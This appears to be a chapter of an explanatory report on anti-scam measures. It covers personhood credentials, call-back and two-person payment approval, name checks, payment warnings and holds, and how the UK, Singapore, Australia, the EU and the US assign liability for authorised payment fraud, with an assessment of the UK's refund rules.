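Some scams don't impersonate anyone in particular. A stranger on a dating app may be an AI agent with a thousand other accounts, and a registry of companies won't help detect it. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for people to prove they are human without revealing who they are.

An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then gives them one. The person can then use cryptography to prove to a website that they hold a valid credential without revealing which. Each website sees a different code for the same person, so sites can't compare codes to track them. If a site bans someone for running a scam, they can't come back with a new account.

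This could make automated friendship scams much more expensive, because each credential would support only one account per site. It would do less against scams run by people. The trafficked workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed could qualify for credentials because they are human, and other people would rent theirs out. Singapore's experience with SIM cards shows how hard that is to prevent. The country limits each person to ten postpaid SIM cards and can cane people who supply cards to scammers, yet police cut off more than 47,500 scam-related mobile lines in the first half of 2026.

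The main objection is about privacy, because someone has to check that each person gets only one credential, which usually means collecting identity documents or biometric data. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises for this purpose. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting data there. Cryptography can hide which credential someone used, but it can't stop a government from refusing to issue one to a dissident or websites from demanding one for every comment. People without documents could lose access to much of the internet.

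To reduce these risks, Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single one controls who counts as a person. Being refused by one issuer would then do less harm, but someone might collect a credential from each, which would weaken the limit on accounts. The case for credentials is strongest where strangers build trust and later ask for money, as on dating apps. It is weak for bank calls, because a customer who knows the caller is human still doesn't know whether they work for the bank.

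## Payment checks, delays and who bears the loss

Proof that a text comes from a registered sender, or that a stranger online is human, doesn't show whether people should send money. Once a scammer has convinced someone, the last chance to prevent the loss is when they make the payment. A company can require another check before money leaves its account, and a bank can warn the customer, delay the payment or refuse it. If the payment goes through anyway, the law determines whether the customer or a company bears the loss, which affects how hard companies work to prevent future scams.

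### Stopping a fake request from the boss

Suppose an accounts clerk receives an email late on a Friday, apparently from the finance director. It says the company is secretly buying a competitor and must pay a £180,000 deposit that day to the account listed. A minute later, a voice exactly like the director's asks by phone whether the email has arrived, and the clerk believes both the email and the call.

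A call-back rule would still stop the payment. Before paying a new account, the clerk must phone the person who asked for the payment, using the number in the company directory. A scammer who can imitate the director's voice can't easily answer the director's phone, so the clerk reaches the real director, who says there is no deal. The same rule could have exposed the fake video call at Arup. It fails if the clerk uses a number from the email, or if staff are afraid to apply it to executives.

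With two-person approval, one employee enters a payment and another releases it. If each misses 20% of fake requests and their mistakes are independent, 4% get past both. But if the second person only reads the same email, and accepts 90% of the fakes that fooled the first, 18% get through. To stop the payment in the example, the second person would probably have to ask for something the scammer hadn't supplied, such as the signed contract.

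A company can also limit changes to bank details, for example by blocking payments to new details for two days and notifying the contact it already has. This works best against fake invoices, because the real supplier hears about the change and can object. The fake deposit has no existing contact to notify, so the delay would only give someone time to mention the deal to the director on Monday.

As with passkeys, the case for these rules rests more on how they work than on trials. The rules are also cheap to follow. If a company makes 600 such calls a year and each takes ten minutes, the calls take 100 hours, or about $3,500 at the average US wage. The average loss per complaint of business email compromise was $123,000, so preventing one such loss every 35 years would cover the cost of the calls.

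### Checking the name on the account

A consumer's bank can check whether the name they typed matches the name on the recipient's account. In the UK's system, Confirmation of Payee, the sender's bank asks the recipient's bank and tells the customer the result. The largest UK banking groups introduced the check from 2020, covering around 90% of transactions, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a report for the UK's payments regulator. ("APP" stands for authorised push payment, the British term for a payment that customers make themselves.) Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025.

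A scammer can get around the name check by preparing the victim for a mismatch, perhaps by saying that a law firm keeps its clients' money under another name. In a marketplace scam, the seller can give the account holder's real name, so the names match even if the seller never plans to send the goods.

Where people see the result of the name check may also matter. Open Banking's *Using behavioral insights and experimentation to prevent APP fraud* (2021) describes an online experiment with 1,478 UK adults who used an app that starts a payment and then passes them to their bank. When the bank showed both the name check and the fraud warning, 20% made a fraudulent payment. When the app showed the name check and the bank showed the warning, 26% did. These were preliminary results from about half the planned sample.

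### Warnings before a payment

The same report gives results for 8,606 people who used different versions of a banking app. Each person considered payments for a kitchen, a laptop and a tax bill, one of which was fraudulent. They earned money for making genuine payments and lost money for making the fraudulent one or cancelling a genuine one.

The ordinary app already had standard warnings. Some versions added buttons for cancelling the payment, saving it for later or calling the bank. Others showed warnings only when the software flagged a payment as risky. In the table, cancelling a payment counts as identifying it as a scam, and discrimination (d′) and the response criterion (c) are calculated from the published averages.

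| App | Made the fraudulent payment | Genuine payments made | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 57% | 0.95 | −0.30 |
| Ordinary, extra buttons | 10% | 43% | 1.11 | −0.73 |
| Warnings on risky payments only | 23% | 65% | 1.12 | −0.18 |
| Warnings on risky payments only, extra buttons | 4% | 50% | 1.75 | −0.88 |

Adding buttons to the ordinary app mostly made people more cautious, so they cancelled more genuine payments as well as more fraudulent ones. Combining the buttons with targeted warnings worked much better, cutting fraudulent payments by 18 percentage points and genuine ones by 7. Open Banking concludes that people may need an easy way to cancel a payment more than they need further information about fraud.

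A real bank should expect a smaller benefit than the experiment found. Its software flagged every scam, and the software's only mistakes were flagging some genuine payments. A third of the payments were fraudulent, far more than in real life, and nobody had spent weeks persuading participants to trust the recipient. The experiment may also have overstated the harm to legitimate business, if some of the genuine payments looked suspicious.

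Each person saw only three payments, so the experiment also can't show how people respond to a warning they have seen a hundred times. Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a review for the regulator, recommends removing warnings from low-risk payments to reduce warning fatigue. It adds that people may already be committed to the purchase by the time they reach the payment screen. A warning on the marketplace where they found the laptop might therefore work better than one from the bank.

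### Holding payments and locking accounts

A customer can dismiss a warning immediately, but delaying the payment gives them time to talk to someone. Since the end of October 2024, UK banks that suspect fraud have been able to delay a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before. Bank staff told Frontier Economics that specialist teams often have to speak to the customer directly to break the scammer's "spell".

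Long scams give banks several chances to intervene. According to a UK parliamentary group's *APP Fraud report 2025* (2025), victims of romance scams make ten payments on average before they or their bank realise what is happening. If each call from the bank had a 10% chance of changing the customer's mind, calls about the first five payments would stop 41% of these scams. That figure assumes the calls are independent, though, which they aren't in practice, and scammers often coach victims on what to tell the bank.

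Money is much harder to get back once it has been sent. In the first year of the UK's refund rules, sending banks recovered only 16% of the money in claims that qualified for a refund.

Most of the payments that banks hold are genuine. Frontier Economics found that scams took about £116 of every £1 million sent through Faster Payments, the UK's system for near-instant transfers. If a bank's software caught half of that money and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine payments, it would hold about £170 of genuine payments for every £1 it stopped from reaching a scammer. Someone whose deposit on a house arrives three days late could lose the purchase. Banks can reduce these delays by holding only unusual payments, such as a large first transfer to a new recipient.

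Customers of Singapore's largest banks can also lock part of their savings in advance so that nobody can transfer it online. This works well against a criminal who has stolen a login, but less well if the owner wants to pay the scammer. Even then, having to visit a branch or cash machine to unlock the money adds a delay.

Since July 2025, Singapore's police have been able to order banks to restrict the account of someone who refuses to believe they are being scammed. An order lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it up to five times. This seriously restricts adults who have committed no crime. But many victims, like most of those the FBI contacted in 2025, don't know they are being scammed, and a warning alone may not convince them all.

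### Who bears the loss

In 2018, Fiona Philipp, a British woman, sent £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates because a scammer had convinced her that she was protecting the money. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that her bank had no general duty to refuse a payment she had clearly authorised. Braithwaite (2024) explains in *‘Authorized push payment’ bank fraud* that the law left most such victims with no way to get their money back.

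Most countries' laws distinguish between payments a thief makes and payments the customer makes, even when the same lie led to both. Governments have started to change this in different ways.

| Place | Who must refund an authorised payment scam | Telecoms companies and online platforms |
|---|---|---|
| UK | The sending and receiving banks, half each, up to £85,000 | Pay no share of refunds |
| Singapore | Nobody under its framework, which covers payments made with stolen logins | Telecoms companies pay for stolen-login scams if they failed in their duties and the bank did not |
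| Australia | Companies that broke their duties to prevent scams | Have duties alongside banks |
| EU (reform agreed in 2025) | The bank, mainly when the scammer posed as the bank | Platforms must repay banks if they knew about fraudulent content and left it up |
| US | Usually nobody | Pay no share of refunds |

The UK's refund rules took effect on 7 October 2024. Individuals, very small businesses and charities can claim from their own bank, which normally has to pay within five business days. It may deduct up to £100, and it recovers half of what it pays from the bank that received the money. The victim's bank can refuse if the customer didn't take enough care, for example by ignoring a specific warning, but not if the customer's vulnerability made it hard for them to protect themselves. The rules exclude international payments, so they would not have helped Philipp. According to Seers,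 a Reuters reporter, the UK was still the only country with mandatory refunds for these scams in June 2026.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which began in December 2024, covers phishing in which people enter their login details on a fake site. Banks must send alerts about payments and impose a 12-hour wait before someone can make risky transactions from a new device. If the bank fails in its duties, it bears the loss. If the bank meets its duties but the telecoms company fails to block scam texts as required, the telecoms company bears the loss. If both meet their duties, the customer bears it. The framework doesn't cover people who send their savings to a fake investment site.

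Australia's parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It allows fines of about A$50 million for companies that don't take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. The duties apply to an industry only once the government has designated it, and the first targets are banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms. Victims can seek compensation from a company that broke the rules, but they have no automatic right to a refund.

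The EU's governments and parliament provisionally agreed on their reform in November 2025, and banks will have a transition period before it applies. The rules respond to large losses. The Payments Association (2026), a UK industry body, cites European figures of €2.5 billion in fraudulent bank transfers, though this includes transfers the customer didn't make.

In the US, federal law protects consumers when a thief makes an electronic payment from their account, but generally not when consumers make the payment themselves. Zelle, a payment network owned by large banks, has required refunds for some impostor scams since 2023. Bank wires, such as the one the home buyers sent, come under different rules, which generally let the receiving bank rely on the account number even if the name is wrong, as long as the bank doesn't know about the mismatch.

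### Whether the UK's law reduced fraud

The argument for making banks pay is that they can prevent the loss more easily than customers can. A customer sees one payment, while a bank can compare it with millions of others. The receiving bank can also notice when £40,000 suddenly arrives in a student's account and is sent on. Before October 2024, the receiving bank usually paid nothing, so it had little financial reason to look for such transfers.

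Frontier Economics found that banks strengthened their checks, and that the value of scams over Faster Payments was 21% (£73 million a year) lower in the first year of the rules than in April to December 2023. Figures from other sources and periods are mixed.

| Source of figures | Comparison | Change in losses |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | First half of 2024 with first half of 2023 | −18% |
| Frontier Economics | October 2024 to September 2025 with April to December 2023 | −21% |
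| UK Finance, the banks' trade body | 2025 with 2024 | +19% |
| UK Finance | First half of 2026 with first half of 2025 | +22% |

The first row, from a summary by Plenitude Consulting, shows that losses were already falling before the law took effect. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* reports that the number of cases fell by 20% in 2024, which banks attributed to better detection technology and growing public awareness. In the same month that the refund rules began, more banks started checking payees' names and all banks gained the power to hold payments for longer. Any of these could therefore explain a fall after the law took effect.

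The early fall doesn't settle the question, because banks may have started preparing when the regulator published its final rules in December 2023. Every bank also came under the rules on the same day, so there is no comparison group.

The differences between firms are better evidence. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by 23% at most. Some of this would have happened anyway, since firms tend to move closer to the average after an unusually bad period. The same effect would predict rises among firms that started with low rates, and one firm whose customers had sent relatively little to scammers saw its rate rise by 64%. But the worst firms had received 25 to 40 times as much scam money as the best, relative to their size, and falls as large as 94% are unlikely to be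 luck. One firm that had rarely refunded customers called the rules "the main driver" of its investment. The law probably caused part of the fall, though nobody can say how much.

The UK Finance figures increased partly because of when scams are counted. Frontier Economics counts scams when they happen, while UK Finance counts them when a bank closes the claim. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims banks closed in 2025 were about scams from before the law.

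That explanation works less well for 2026. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports 138,345 cases of authorised payment scams in the first half of the year, about 27,700 (25%) more than a year earlier, with losses of £316 million. Investment scams made up about 4% of cases in early 2024. If that share still holds, only about 5,500 of the 2026 cases were investment scams, so late reports of them can't account for most of the increase. Most cases were purchase scams, which people usually discover within weeks. The number of scams therefore seems to be rising again, even if it would have risen faster without the law.

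Fraud has also grown in Ireland, which has no such law. The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026) reports that more than 10% of people in Ireland said they had been victims of fraud in 2025, up from 3.9% in 2019. These figures cover all kinds of fraud over a longer period, so they are only weak evidence of what might have happened in the UK without the law.

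Regulators could learn more from the next change to the £85,000 limit by raising it at different times for randomly chosen banks and comparing losses. The comparison might overstate the policy's benefit, however, if scammers moved to customers of banks still under the old limit.

### Whether refunds make people careless

Banks worried that customers would take more risks if someone else paid for their mistakes, which economists call moral hazard. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) sees no indication that people have become significantly less cautious. In the first 18 months, banks refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in scams that the rules covered.

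Rejection rates may understate how often customers are careless or invent scams. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims by value because the customer hadn't taken enough care, but they told Frontier Economics that this ground for refusal is hard to use even when they think a customer was careless. They rejected 0.5% of claims by value because the customer had invented the scam, and a few banks suspect there are more such cases that they can't prove.

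Most people don't know about the refunds, which is a better reason to doubt that refunds have made many people careless. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers had heard of the policy, and only half of scam victims tried to get their money back. That could change as more people receive refunds.

If carelessness increased, it would probably show up first in online shopping, where people might risk a few hundred pounds on a bargain but not their savings. Low-value scams rose in spring and summer 2025, but scammers switching to smaller sums to avoid the banks' checks could also explain that. Customers also still have something to lose, since the average purchase scam in early 2026 cost about £690 and a £100 deduction leaves the victim with about a seventh of the loss.

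A bank could test this directly by telling a random half of its customers about their right to a refund, then counting how many in each half paid scammers over the next year. It would have to count scams from its own records as well as from claims, because people who know about refunds are more likely to report a loss.

### What the law moved and what it missed

Refunds depend on how the scammer takes the money, which gives scammers a reason to choose routes the rules don't cover. Losses to scams that used international payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though they were already growing before the rules came in. The consumer group Which? also points to a sharp increase in transfers between accounts at the same bank, which the rules don't cover either.

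These gaps help explain why people get back less than 88% of their total losses. Banks returned 65% of all losses in the first half of 2026, counting losses the rules don't cover. In the first year, the share returned ranged from 21% at one firm to 94% at another, partly because firms recorded their data differently.

The gaps also affect whether the policy was worth its cost. Frontier Economics estimates a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million by subtracting banks' extra costs of £44 million to £56 million a year from the £73 million fall in fraud. If the law caused the whole increase in international scams, and also reduced the scams that victims have yet to report, the result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million.

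Neither calculation includes the cost of delaying genuine payments, which the regulator had predicted would be £6 million to £25 million a year. That could cancel out most or all of the gain. The calculations also leave out two benefits, the distress that people were spared and any growth in fraud that the law prevented. Frontier Economics reasonably considers the overall effect positive, though the figures alone can't establish this. It found that the extra checks fell mainly on risky payments and that the total number of Faster Payments kept growing.

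Banks' main objection is that they pay for scams that start elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, 58% of cases began on online platforms and 16% through phone calls and texts, and each channel accounted for a third of the losses. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) calls for tougher duties on the largest platforms. UK Finance's members would benefit if others shared the losses, but the objection follows from the same reasoning that made banks liable. A platform can remove a fake advert before anyone sees it, while a bank has to persuade each victim separately. The Payment Systems Regulator also says that technology and telecoms companies must help tackle scams.

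How a law divides the loss matters as much as how many companies it includes. Suppose a new check would cost a company £60,000 a year and prevent £100,000 of losses. A company that bore the whole loss would introduce the check. If two companies split the loss equally, each would save only £50,000, so neither would pay for the check alone. A platform that bears none of the loss wouldn't spend even £1,000 on it. Making platforms share the loss equally with banks would give platforms a reason to act but weaken the banks' reason.

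Laws that make a company pay when it breaks a specific duty, as in Singapore and Australia, can avoid this problem, because a company that fails could face the full loss. But someone has to prove the failure, which is difficult when a scam starts with an advert, continues in a private chat and ends with a bank transfer. A government could combine the two approaches by making the bank refund the victim within days, as in the UK, and then letting the bank recover the money from a platform that had ignored reports of the advert. The EU's reform does this for some scams, but a victim of a fake investment will usually have no right to a refund from the bank.
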